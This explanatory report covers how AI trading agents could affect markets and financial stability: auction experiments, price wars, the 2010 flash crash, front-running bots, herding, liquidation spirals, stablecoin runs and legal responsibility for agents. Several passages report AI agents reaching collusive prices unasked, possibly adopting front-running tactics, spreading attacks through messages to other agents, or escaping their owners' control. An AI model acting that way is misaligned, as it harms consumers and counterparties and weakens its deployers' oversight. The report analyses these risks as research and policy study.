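Many financial markets are continuous double auctions. Buyers announce bids and sellers announce offers whenever they like, and a trade happens when someone accepts. In the laboratory version, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth and each seller what it costs. If a buyer who values a unit at $1.50 pays $1.00 to a seller whose cost is $0.20, the buyer gains $0.50 and the seller gains $0.80. The market's efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total possible.

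In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that named random prices. They then barred the programs from buying above a unit's value or selling below its cost. This restriction alone raised efficiency to nearly 100%, about what people achieve. In *Studies on interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government, De Luca, Szostek, Cliff and colleagues (2011) add that prices also moved towards equilibrium, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Without the restriction, prices looked like random noise.

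The restriction works because every trade it permits produces some gain, though not always the largest possible. Imagine two buyers who value a unit at $10 and $6, and two sellers with costs of $4 and $8. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $4 seller, for a gain of $6. If the $10 buyer trades with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer with the $4 seller, the total gain is $4, or 67% of the maximum. Without the restriction, the $6 buyer could buy from the $8 seller, which would destroy $2 of value.

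Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the auction's structure rather than the traders' intelligence. Later work has weakened this conclusion. In 1997 Cliff showed that random traders miss the equilibrium price under some ordinary patterns of supply and demand. For example, if ten buyers each value a unit at $2 and five sellers each have a cost of $1, competition among the buyers should push the price close to $2, but random traders would trade at prices scattered between $1 and $2. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original results and found that they depend crucially on a subtle assumption about the auction's rules. But in the simulations of *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency*, smart traders could make the market less efficient, and restricting them helped.

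Gode and Sunder's result suggests that a simple rule in an AI agent's smart account could prevent some of the harm done by a bad trader. Their rule stopped programs from trading at a loss, whereas an ordinary spending cap of $100 would still let an agent pay $90 for something worth $10. The experiment also gave each program the exact value of every unit it traded. Nobody can give an agent the same information about a memecoin, whose value depends on what other people will pay for it later.

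### Software against people

In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), Das, Hanson, Kephart and colleagues at IBM put people and trading programs in the same auction for the first time. They ran six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and programs. To give people a chance to trade with the programs, they paused the programs for about one or five seconds at a time, resuming them early for certain market events.

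The researchers compared each group's gains with what it would have earned if every trade had happened at the equilibrium price. On average, the programs earned 102.6% of that amount and the people 87.6%. A group can exceed 100% by getting better prices at the other group's expense. These averages imply that the programs gained only about a quarter of what the people lost. Nobody gained the rest, because some worthwhile trades never took place or the wrong traders made them.

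Prices in the mixed markets also stayed away from equilibrium, although markets with only people or only these programs usually reach it. Testing AI agents only against each other could therefore miss problems that appear when people trade too.

Six experiments are not many, and De Luca, Szostek and colleagues found that nobody had replicated them for a decade. De Luca and Cliff, who both worked on that review, then replicated them and, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, tested a newer strategy that did better against people than the earlier programs had. Grossklags and Schmidt ran 18 sessions with a simpler kind of program. Telling people that software was taking part made the market more efficient, while keeping it secret made the market less efficient than one with people alone. On a blockchain, an address doesn't reveal whether a person or a program controls it, so people normally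 don't know whether they are trading with software.

A contest at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s showed how a trading strategy can succeed only because others don't use it. The winning program waited until other traders' bids and offers had nearly met, then took the deal, profiting from prices the others had established. When every trader in a market uses this strategy, they all wait, and there is little trading until a burst just before the close. If deployers all copied one successful trading agent, they could similarly remove the conditions that made it successful.

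### Price wars between programs

Programs that set shop prices face a different problem because each must respond to its rivals' latest prices. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated five sellers of the same product. A quarter of shoppers checked one seller's price, a quarter checked two, and half checked all five. Shoppers varied in how much they would pay. If the most anyone would pay is $100 and the product costs nothing to make, the profits are as follows.

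| What all five sellers do | Profit per seller for each shopper in the market |
|---|---|
| Pick random prices from a range calculated with game theory | $1.29 |
| Choose the most profitable reply to rivals' current prices | $3.37 |
| Keep moving the price in one direction until profit falls, then reverse | $3.87 |
| Agree to charge $50, as a perfect cartel would | $5.00 |

In the second case, prices moved in cycles. The cheapest seller attracted 65% of shoppers, made up of everyone who checked all five prices and its share of those who checked one or two. Each program therefore undercut the others slightly, and the price fell from $50 to about $2. At that point a program could earn more by charging $50 and selling only to the 5% of shoppers who had checked no other seller. The price jumped back to $50, and the undercutting began again.

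The trial-and-error programs in the third row had the least information and earned the most. But if one seller switched to the best-reply program, its profit rose to $6.90 per shopper and the other four sellers' profits fell to $2.25. Every seller so had a reason to switch, and once all had switched, each earned less than before. Shoppers might welcome the lower prices, but a price that keeps swinging between $2 and $50 is hard to plan around.

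Kephart and colleagues also found that when all sellers used the best-reply program, the seller that changed its prices most often made the most profit. They expected an arms race in speed, with sellers flooding price comparison sites with requests. A bookseller checking a million titles a day, at 20 seconds per comparison, would have about 230 requests running at all times and would never buy anything from its rivals. They proposed charging for price information, perhaps a fraction of a cent per comparison. There was no convenient way to collect such small payments in 2000, but x402 now makes them possible.

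These were simulations with one product and known demand. The best-reply program also needed detailed information about shoppers that real sellers rarely have. The result about incentives seems more robust than the exact cycle, since it requires only that undercutting is profitable until others retaliate.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure of automated trading happened in American stock markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate shares and futures, jointly investigated it. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

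Markets were already falling because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Buyers' standing orders for it had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, it had combined manual orders with programs that also considered price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

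The rule made the program sell faster as trading volume rose. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000 a minute, the program would aim to sell 2,700, even if no new long-term buyer had arrived.

High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades many times a second, passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They first bought about 3,300 more E-mini contracts than they sold, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. In the 14 seconds to 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%, and buyers' standing orders dropped below 1% of the morning's level.

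At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so its sales alone were not enough to keep the market down.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell, and some firms withdrew while they checked whether the prices were real, so orders to sell at any price found almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. prices, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges cancelled the trades that were at least 60% out of line, but did not cancel sales at half price.

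Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They identified the 16 busiest accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding little. On the earlier days, these accounts took part in about 34% of trading by volume, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The fund wanted to sell almost 19 times as many. The researchers found little evidence that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices changed during the fall. The fast traders kept trading much as they did on a normal day, which was far from enough to absorb the sale.

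This makes it hard to blame the crash on a malfunction or on any single program. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The role of the fund's program is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price.

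Tomašev and colleagues treat the crash as a warning that a failure in a market of AI agents could spread to the human economy. The comparison is reasonable, although this crash happened without AI. People chose an instruction that left out the price while the market was weak. A deployer could make the same mistake by telling an agent to sell a large holding by the end of the day. A capable agent might detect the price collapse and stop selling, or it might follow the instruction.

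The recovery is less likely to be repeated in token markets. It depended on an exchange that could stop trading and on cancelled trades. American regulators soon added five-minute trading pauses for any large company's share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. No single exchange can pause all trading in a token that trades on several blockchains, and nobody can normally cancel the trades once they settle.

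### Paying to go first on a blockchain

AI agents that trade on blockchains already compete with simpler bots. A submitted trade normally waits in public view until one of the network's computers puts it in order with other transactions and adds the batch, called a block, to the ledger. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented bots that watched trades waiting on Ethereum and paid higher fees to get their own transactions placed first.

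A bot that sees a pending order can profit by trading just ahead of it. Suppose a trading pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. An agent submits an order to spend $10,000, which should buy 9,091 tokens. The bot spends $10,000 first, which raises the price, so the agent gets only 7,576 tokens, about 17% fewer. The bot then sells its tokens for about $11,803, a profit of $1,803 before fees. If the agent had required at least 9,000 tokens, its order would have failed instead of going through at the higher price.

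Bots also exploit price differences between trading venues, which can be useful because it brings prices into line. But the race to be first has costs whatever the opportunity is. If two bots see the same chance to make $1,803, each has a reason to keep raising the fee it offers until the fee approaches that amount. Daian and colleagues observed bots bidding against each other in this way. Much of the profit then goes to whoever orders the transactions. On Ethereum at the time, a losing bot's transaction usually still took up space in the block, leaving less room for ordinary users, who could pay higher fees as a result.

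Daian and colleagues also identified a danger to the blockchain itself. If the trades in a recent block offer much more profit than the normal reward for adding a new block, the people who run the computers that order transactions have a reason to rewrite the recent block and take that profit. Users could then no longer rely on a payment that appeared to have settled.

Much of the bidding has since moved to specialist block builders, who receive transactions and payments privately. Allen and colleagues report that the infrastructure behind nearly half of Ethereum's blocks now uses trusted computing, which can keep pending trades hidden while a builder arranges them, though that share doesn't measure how much users lose. With more of this activity hidden, open bidding wars have become a poorer guide to how much bots earn.

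These bots are the earlier traders most similar to AI agents with wallets. They work in the same markets, pay with the same assets and need no human approval. An AI agent is more likely to become their victim if it trades large amounts in small pools without setting the minimum amount it will accept. An agent told only to make money might also adopt the bots' methods, which require neither customers nor a product.

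### High prices without an agreement

Competing programs can also end up barely competing. Kephart and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they gave two sellers a learning method called Q-learning. A program using this method tries different prices and gradually estimates how much profit each will bring, now and later, given its rival's current price. When both programs gave enough weight to future profits, one learned to end price wars early with a sharp cut, and the other then went back up to the price a monopolist would charge. On the dollar scale used earlier, the price never fell below $44, and together the sellers earned 97% of what a perfect cartel would have made.

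Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied this more systematically and found that Q-learning programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed them to retaliate, but the threat of retaliation made undercutting unattractive.

Faster responses make the threat of a price war more effective at deterring undercutting. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a day at the high price, and one could take the whole $100 by undercutting until the other responds. If the response takes a day, the undercutter gains an extra $50 before the price war begins. If it takes a minute, the gain is about 3.5 cents. Speed can therefore help prevent price wars between programs that consider the future, although it can intensify them between programs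 that look only at the present.

One objection was that Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, far more than a real business could run. Fish and colleagues (2024) weakened that objection by showing that pricing agents built on large language models reached high prices quickly. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went, partly because the agents were avoiding a price war. A deployer could therefore get collusive prices from an agent without asking for them, and an investigator might find no agreement or message between the sellers.

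Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found similar behaviour in a simulated financial market. Hadfield and Koh explain that the traders' algorithms learned to trade cautiously, which kept their joint profits high, even though random price movements made it hard to tell what the others were doing. The cause was closer to a mistake than a strategy, because an algorithm that tried trading aggressively and happened to lose money would often stop trading that way.

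Suppose cautious trading earns a certain $10, while aggressive trading averages $20 with a standard deviation of $100. Aggressive trading has a 46% chance of looking worse after one attempt and a 16% chance after 100. The chance falls below 0.1% only after about 1,000 attempts. If every algorithm gives up on aggressive trading early, they all trade cautiously and profit together, though none has learned to punish the others.

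Hadfield and Koh cite Abada and Lambin (2023), who argue that algorithms may collude because they experiment too little, and that forcing them to keep experimenting pushes prices back towards the competitive level. If they are right, some of the collusion in these studies results from how researchers trained the algorithms, and better training could remove it, though not where algorithms have really learned to retaliate.

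There are other reasons to doubt that the results would hold in real markets. The experiments usually have a few sellers who meet repeatedly, with no newcomers to undercut them. Kephart and colleagues' method became unmanageable with three or more sellers, because the table of possible prices grew too large. They also found that two learning programs usually settled into stable pricing when they gave little weight to future profits. When the programs gave future profits more weight, they kept prices high but never quite settled. Buyers may also have agents, and Hadfield and Koh point out that AI shoppers could compare more offers with less effort, which would strengthen competition.

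The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose after stations adopted the software, but not at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This pattern fits the view that the software reduced competition, and is hard to explain if it only helped each station predict demand. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Petrol stations also suit collusion unusually well, because they sell nearly the same product, see each other's prices and rarely face new local competitors. Online services that sell to agents can also have close substitutes and visible prices, but new sellers can enter the market within hours.

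## How agents' holdings could spread a financial shock

Many of the trading firms involved in the flash crash of 2010 ran their own programs, whereas deployers of AI agents often rent the same few models, so their agents could respond to an event in the same way at the same time. If those agents hold enough assets, their sales can lower prices, force borrowers to sell and set off withdrawals that also hurt people who have never used an agent.

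### When many agents make the same choice

Take an exchange pool that holds 10 million tokens and $10 million, so that a token costs one dollar. As in the earlier pool examples, the product of the two amounts stays constant, so a sale that raises the number of tokens by some factor lowers the number of dollars by the same factor, and the price falls by that factor squared. If the pool starts with *x* tokens and receives *s* more, then, ignoring fees:

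new price / old price = (*x* / (*x* + *s*))²

One agent that sells 100,000 tokens lowers the price by about 2%, because (10/10.1)² is 0.980. Thirty agents that each sell 100,000 lower it by about 41%, because (10/13)² is 0.592. Together they receive $2.31 million for tokens that were worth $3 million. The first to sell gets about $99,000 and the last about $59,600, so each agent also has a reason to sell before the others. If the token trades elsewhere too, buyers seeking a bargain would soon push the price partway back up.

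Suppose each of the thirty agents has a 10% chance of selling on any given day. If they decide independently, three sell on an average day and the price drops by about 6%. Ten or more sell on the same day only about once in six years. If they all use one model and always make the same decision, all thirty sell on one day in ten.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves that adding more agents doesn't dilute this risk. It measures risk as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a shared model has a 1% chance of a fault that costs every agent $1,000. The average loss is $10 per agent, but the average in the worst 5% of cases is $200, however many agents there are. If each agent instead had its own independent 1% chance of a fault, the loss per agent in a very large group would stay close to $10 even in the worst 5% of cases.

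Agents that use different models may still amplify a shock if they respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee also consider this case, in which each agent's loss includes a fraction λ of the others' average loss. This multiplies the group's losses by 1/(1 − λ). A loss that starts at $100 per agent grows to $125 if λ is 0.2, as it might be in calm markets, and to $500 if λ is 0.8, as it might be in a panic. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents copy each other more under stress, but nobody has tested this. All of their numbers are illustrative.

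An attacker can also compromise agents through the messages they send each other. If each compromised agent passes the attack to an average of 0.8 others through shared software, the attack dies out. If each also compromises an average of 0.4 others by sending them a plausible request, the total rises to 1.2, and an outbreak can reach about 31% of a large group, according to Nagaraj and Lee's formula.

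Two agents built on the same model won't always act alike, because they may have different instructions, data and holdings, and a language model's output is partly random. Experiments are needed to find out how similar their trades would be.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Traders are herding when they ignore their own information and copy other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used four language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals and published in 2009. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Hansen and Lee gave the models the traders' instructions and averaged the results.

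In the simpler version, following one's own signal is always best. The models followed their own signal in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, there may be no news, in which case the asset is worth 50. The price in this version adjusts slowly to other people's trades, and copying them can be profitable.

| Behaviour in the second version | Finance professionals | AI agents | AI agents given advice on maximising profit |
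|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd whatever their signal | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The agents in the middle column never herded, but only because they ignored useful evidence. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if the earlier trades carried no information. A trader who took those trades into account would have valued it at 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, and bought in either case.

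When Hansen and Lee advised the agents on making the best decision, their average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95, and its standard deviation more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the two groups faced different trading histories, but it suggests that deployers who want profit have a reason to give instructions that produce herding.

The colours of the signals could also mislead the agents. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the agents followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, they did so only 50.8% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they traded the wrong way on both signals. People might make such mistakes too, but thousands of agents running on the same model could all make them on the same day.

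Prices can also rise too far because traders expect them to keep rising. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a 30-period market in which 20 copies of a model traded an asset that was always worth 14. The typical gap between price and value was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, compared with about 21 for the average price in 19 markets with human traders. The copies' strategies also varied less than people's, which is reassuring only while the shared strategy is good.

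Later experiments with more models were less reassuring. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models in a similar market and found typical gaps from 0.03 for DeepSeek V3 to 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The newer Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 0.2. An upgrade could therefore make a market more or less stable, and would change every agent that used the model. Changing the agents' instructions could also make bubbles larger or smaller. Like people, the agents expected recent price rises to continue, but they acted on their forecasts more readily than people usually do.

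Mixing models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied 15 models in markets of six agents over 50 periods. The agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and their forecasts helped to set it:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents expect a price of 100, the price is about 98, so an optimistic forecast nearly comes true. Some mixed markets settled near 60, while others with the same set-up formed bubbles, defined as prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents used models that produced them on their own. More advanced models often began to follow the trend when others did, which could raise their profits and make prices swing more.

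Similar instructions can matter as much as a shared model. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* simulates a stock market in which language models act as different kinds of investor. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), similar prompts in that market led to correlated behaviour that could affect stability. The survey also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their input. Outside finance, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which groups of GPT, Claude and Llama models tended to adopt the majority's choice.

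These results are compatible if a model's tendency to herd depends on its instructions and on what it reads just before deciding. That would make herding hard to predict from the model's name alone. Most of the tested models are also now old. Economists have standard measures of herding among investors, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied one to agents trading in live markets.

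### Forced sales of collateral

A fall in price can force people to sell when they would rather wait. On a blockchain, a borrower typically deposits tokens as collateral and borrows stablecoins against them. If the collateral's value falls below a limit, the lending contract lets anyone repay some or all of the debt and take collateral at a discount. Whoever does this usually sells the tokens at once.

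Suppose borrowers have pledged another 2 million of the tokens in the example, in four groups of 500,000. The groups' limits are 65, 55, 52 and 45 cents per token, and all forced sales go through the same pool.

| Event | Tokens sold | Price afterwards | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty agents sell | 3,000,000 | $0.592 | $0.65, already passed |
| First group's collateral is sold | 500,000 | $0.549 | $0.55, just passed |
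| Second group's collateral is sold | 500,000 | $0.510 | $0.52, passed |
| Third group's collateral is sold | 500,000 | $0.476 | $0.45, not reached |

The total fall is 52% instead of 41%. The second and third groups lost their collateral because of other borrowers' forced sales, and the agents' sales alone would not have affected them. If only fifteen agents had sold, the price would have stopped falling at about 76 cents and no borrower would have lost collateral.

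Lenders lose money if the price falls so fast that the collateral sells for less than the debt. If the first group owed 52 cents per token, its collateral would have sold for 57 cents on average, enough to repay the debt. A borrower who owed 70 cents would have left the lender short, because the price could fall to 59 cents before anyone sold the collateral. The lender's depositors might then try to withdraw their money, as Aave's did after the Kelp theft.

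Agents with spare money can dampen a spiral of falling prices and forced sales. A careful agent checks its loan every minute and repays part of it before reaching the limit that would trigger a sale of its collateral. But if it raises the money by selling the same token, it only makes the sale happen earlier. If thirty careful agents did this, they could start the spiral that each was trying to avoid.

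These spirals can happen without AI. On 10 October 2025, a sharp fall in cryptocurrency prices led trading venues to close about $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money, most of it within a day.

### How a run works

A bank or stablecoin issuer can fail even if its assets would eventually cover everything it owes. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in 1983. Their model was of a bank, but the same reasoning applies to a stablecoin:

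1. An issuer has sold 100 million coins and promises to redeem each for a dollar. It has $20 million in cash and $80 million in bonds. The bonds will pay in full when they mature, but would fetch only 85 cents on the dollar today.
2. If people redeem 20 million coins, the cash covers them and nobody loses.
3. If people redeem 60 million, the issuer has to raise another $40 million, which means selling bonds with a face value of $47 million. The other 40 million coins then have only $33 million of bonds behind them, or 82 cents each.
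4. A holder who expects this does better to take a dollar now. Other holders reason the same way. If everyone redeems, the issuer can pay for 88 million coins, and the last 12 million are worthless.

Both calm and panic are therefore self-fulfilling, because it is sensible for holders to do what they expect others to do, whether that is to wait or to run. Even an agent with perfect information about the reserves would have to guess what the other holders will do.

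Agents could speed up redemptions. Suppose $5 million of the issuer's bonds mature each day. If people redeem 60 million coins evenly over ten days, the issuer receives $50 million from maturing bonds, covers the rest with cash, and sells no bonds early. If agents redeem the same 60 million coins within an hour, the issuer has to sell bonds at a loss of about $7 million.

Constant monitoring could also create false alarms. Suppose a data service reports the issuer's reserves every minute, and one report in a million is badly wrong, which works out to about one false alarm every two years. Each error would move only a few agents if they used many separate services, but if they all relied on one, they would all redeem at once. By the time the service published a correction, the issuer might really be short of money.

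Bank runs can already happen quickly. In March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day. Circle held $3.3 billion of the reserves for its stablecoin, USDC, at the bank. USDC fell below 90 cents over the weekend, when banks were closed but blockchains kept operating, and recovered after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Agents would remove some of the remaining delays, such as the time a customer takes to wake up, read the news and log in.

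### Will agents make deposits less stable?

A bank run usually starts with bad news, but agents could also move money because another bank pays more. In *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, Mukherjee (2026) argues that banks profit from customers who leave money in accounts that pay little interest, and that agents will end this inertia. He cites a McKinsey estimate that $65 billion of banks' net interest income is at risk.

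Suppose a bank has $1 billion in deposits, pays 0.1% interest on them and earns 5% by lending the money. It makes $49 million a year before other costs. If a rival offers 4% and agents start moving customers' savings there, the bank can match the rate and make only $10 million, or let the deposits go and perhaps sell its loans at a loss. Even a healthy bank could face a run this way. Deposit insurance, which covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each American bank, gives small savers little reason to leave a weak bank, but it doesn't stop their agents from moving the money to get a better rate.

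Faster withdrawals could also make banks safer. If a bank loses $1 million a month and depositors notice after three years, it has lost $36 million. If their agents notice after two months, it has lost $2 million and may still be able to recover. A bank that knows its depositors are watching might also keep more cash and take fewer risks. In the first version of their herding paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) describe withdrawals from an insolvent bank as justified for each depositor and for depositors as a group. They add that the discipline these withdrawals impose may improve stability if people can tell insolvent banks from solvent ones.

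That condition is hard to meet in a panic. Quick discipline works best against losses that build up slowly and show in a bank's accounts. It doesn't help the solvent issuer in the example, whose holders run because they expect others to run. Banks could protect themselves by holding much more cash, but they would have less money for long-term loans. Both sides may therefore be right, since agents could catch more bad banks early and also bring down a few good ones.

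### Links between chains

Connections between blockchains can weaken a shock by spreading it across several markets. Suppose the token trades in three identical pools, each on a different network, and thirty agents sell their 3 million tokens on one network. If traders quickly buy where the token is cheap and sell where it is expensive until prices match, each pool absorbs about a million tokens, and the price falls 17% everywhere instead of 41% in one place. In the earlier example, a 17% fall would not have brought any borrower to a limit.

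A sale can spread across pools only while the connections between them work. If a bridge pauses, the whole sale stays in one pool and the price there falls by the full 41%. An agent with plenty of USDC on Base can also lose its collateral on Ethereum if the transfer takes twenty minutes and the lending contract liquidates within seconds.

A bridge can also spread a problem from one chain to others, as Kelp's did. Algithami notes that the boundaries between chains concentrate risk. A stablecoin that people use on twenty chains links even more of them. If it fell to 90 cents, an agent that had pledged 10,000 of the coins for a loan of 9,500 dollars in another stablecoin would owe 500 dollars more than its collateral was worth, whichever chain it had borrowed on.

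The shock could then spread beyond blockchains. Stablecoin issuers keep much of their reserves in bank deposits and short-term government debt. A large run would make them withdraw the deposits and sell the debt, which could raise borrowing costs for governments and drain money from banks that had no dealings with agents.

### What central banks and international bodies have said

Officials were concerned about AI in finance before agents had much money. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quoted a warning from a Bank of England staff post that if several firms traded with opaque models, neither they nor their supervisors could easily predict the effect on markets. Hansen and Lee list later warnings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in 2024 that herding was among the most often cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. The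 Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, warned the same year about institutions relying on the same models.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and then act in ways that make stress more likely. American officials were more tentative. In the speech *Artificial Intelligence*, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision presented two scenarios for AI's effects and called both hypothetical (Barr, 2025). ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025) reports that the Federal Reserve's November stability report named public sentiment about AI as an emerging risk, which is separate from the risk of what agents do with money.

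The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warned in June 2025 that the growth of stablecoins could lead to fire sales of safe assets in a crisis. That October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) found significant gaps in how countries regulate cryptocurrency and stablecoins. In December, the IMF described the risks of runs on stablecoins and of people in countries with weak currencies switching to dollar stablecoins.

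These bodies mostly discussed AI and stablecoins separately. Officials have paid much less attention to a run in which agents built on the same AI model redeem the same stablecoin. The closest work in 2026 came from researchers such as Nagaraj and Lee, who stress that their views are not the Federal Reserve's. They recommend limiting dependence on any single AI model in advance because, in their analysis, monitoring cannot remove the shared risk.

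### How large the danger is now

The agents that can be identified on blockchains are far too poor to cause a financial crisis.

| Money | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Likely reserves of agents that passed TRM's strict test | At most $33,000 |
| Vaults with signs of automated execution | $4.65 billion |
| All stablecoins in late 2025 | $300 billion |
| Deposits at American banks | $19 trillion |

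If all the agents in the first row sold $33,000 worth of tokens to the pool in the example, the price would fall by about 0.7%. Allen and colleagues likewise concluded in August 2026 that AI and crypto were still in the very early stages of meaningful integration.

The vaults are a more realistic source of a shock, though much of their software may be simple scripts. They hold $4.65 billion, which is tiny next to American bank deposits but large compared with the market for many tokens. If managers holding 1% of that, or $46.5 million, tried to sell one token through a pool like the one in the example, its price would fall by about 97%. Software could already severely damage the market for a small token and the loans that depend on it. Serious damage to banks or the largest stablecoins would take far more money, or a shock that began elsewhere.

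The ledger also leaves out people and companies who let AI manage ordinary bank and brokerage accounts. Their money could strain a single bank long before it mattered to the whole financial system. If agents managed 15% of a bank's $10 billion in deposits and moved it all on the same morning, the bank would have to find $1.5 billion that day. The bank might have no warning, because an agent's withdrawal from its owner's account can look the same as one made by the owner.

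## Who answers for assets when no owner is in control

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so anyone it has cheated, or whose collateral it has helped wipe out, has to find a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. This usually works, because most agents have an identifiable deployer with a bank account. It can fail when the deployer is anonymous or dead, even though the agent may still be holding money and doing business.

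### What the law assumes

In the United States, an AI system cannot own property, owe a debt or pay damages, so courts have to attribute an agent's transaction to a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other party that the law recognises. This was the position as of August 2026, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case that followed the same logic, in which a federal judge let a product liability claim go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

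The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 already covers contracts that software makes. Under the text in govinfo's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act's definitions, which OpenJurist reproduces, cover programs that act without anyone reviewing each action.

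Suppose an agent orders $5,000 of computing time and never pays. If the provider knows who deployed the agent, the deployer cannot escape the bill just because software placed the order. The deployer might still argue that the agent had no authority to place it, and the Act does not settle when an agent's action is attributable to someone. If nobody knows who deployed the agent, the provider has no one to sue.

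English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things that people can physically possess, and rights that they can enforce, such as debts. A crypto token fits neither category well. The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, passed in December, has a single operative section, which allows a thing to be property even if it belongs to neither category. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that the courts will have to work out the limits of this third category and the rights that go with it.

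The Act does not cover who can be an owner, so it gives an agent no title to the tokens in its wallet. It does help people claim them. *Property Digital Assets Act 2025 explained*, a guide by the law firm SHMA, lists theft, trusts, insolvency and succession on death among the areas where property status matters. A deployer's creditors or heirs would therefore have a firmer claim to an agent's tokens in England than before. Scotland's 2026 Act presumes that whoever controls a digital asset owns it, but it does not make a program an owner either.

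Financial regulators look for the operator of a service, who may not own the money. In 2013 FinCEN, the American agency that combats money laundering, separated users of virtual currency from businesses that exchange or administer it, and classed only the businesses as money transmitters. In 2019 it added mixers, which obscure where money came from. According to Allen and colleagues, this classification underlies the American prosecution of Roman Storm over the mixer Tornado Cash. The prosecution argues that maintaining the service amounted to running a regulated business, which is a different accusation from having written code that nobody can change. If an agent funds and maintains such a service without anyone's instructions, it is unclear who the operator is.

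### Where attribution breaks down

An agent can escape its owner's control in several ways, and they cause different legal problems.

| Situation | Who probably has title | Main obstacle for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer is anonymous | The deployer | Finding someone to sue |
| The deployer has died | The estate, then the heirs | The estate may already have paid out its money |
| The deployer is known, but the keys are sealed | The deployer | Nobody can hand over the agent's funds |
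| Many copies and other agents took part | Depends on who deployed each one | Establishing which agent did what |

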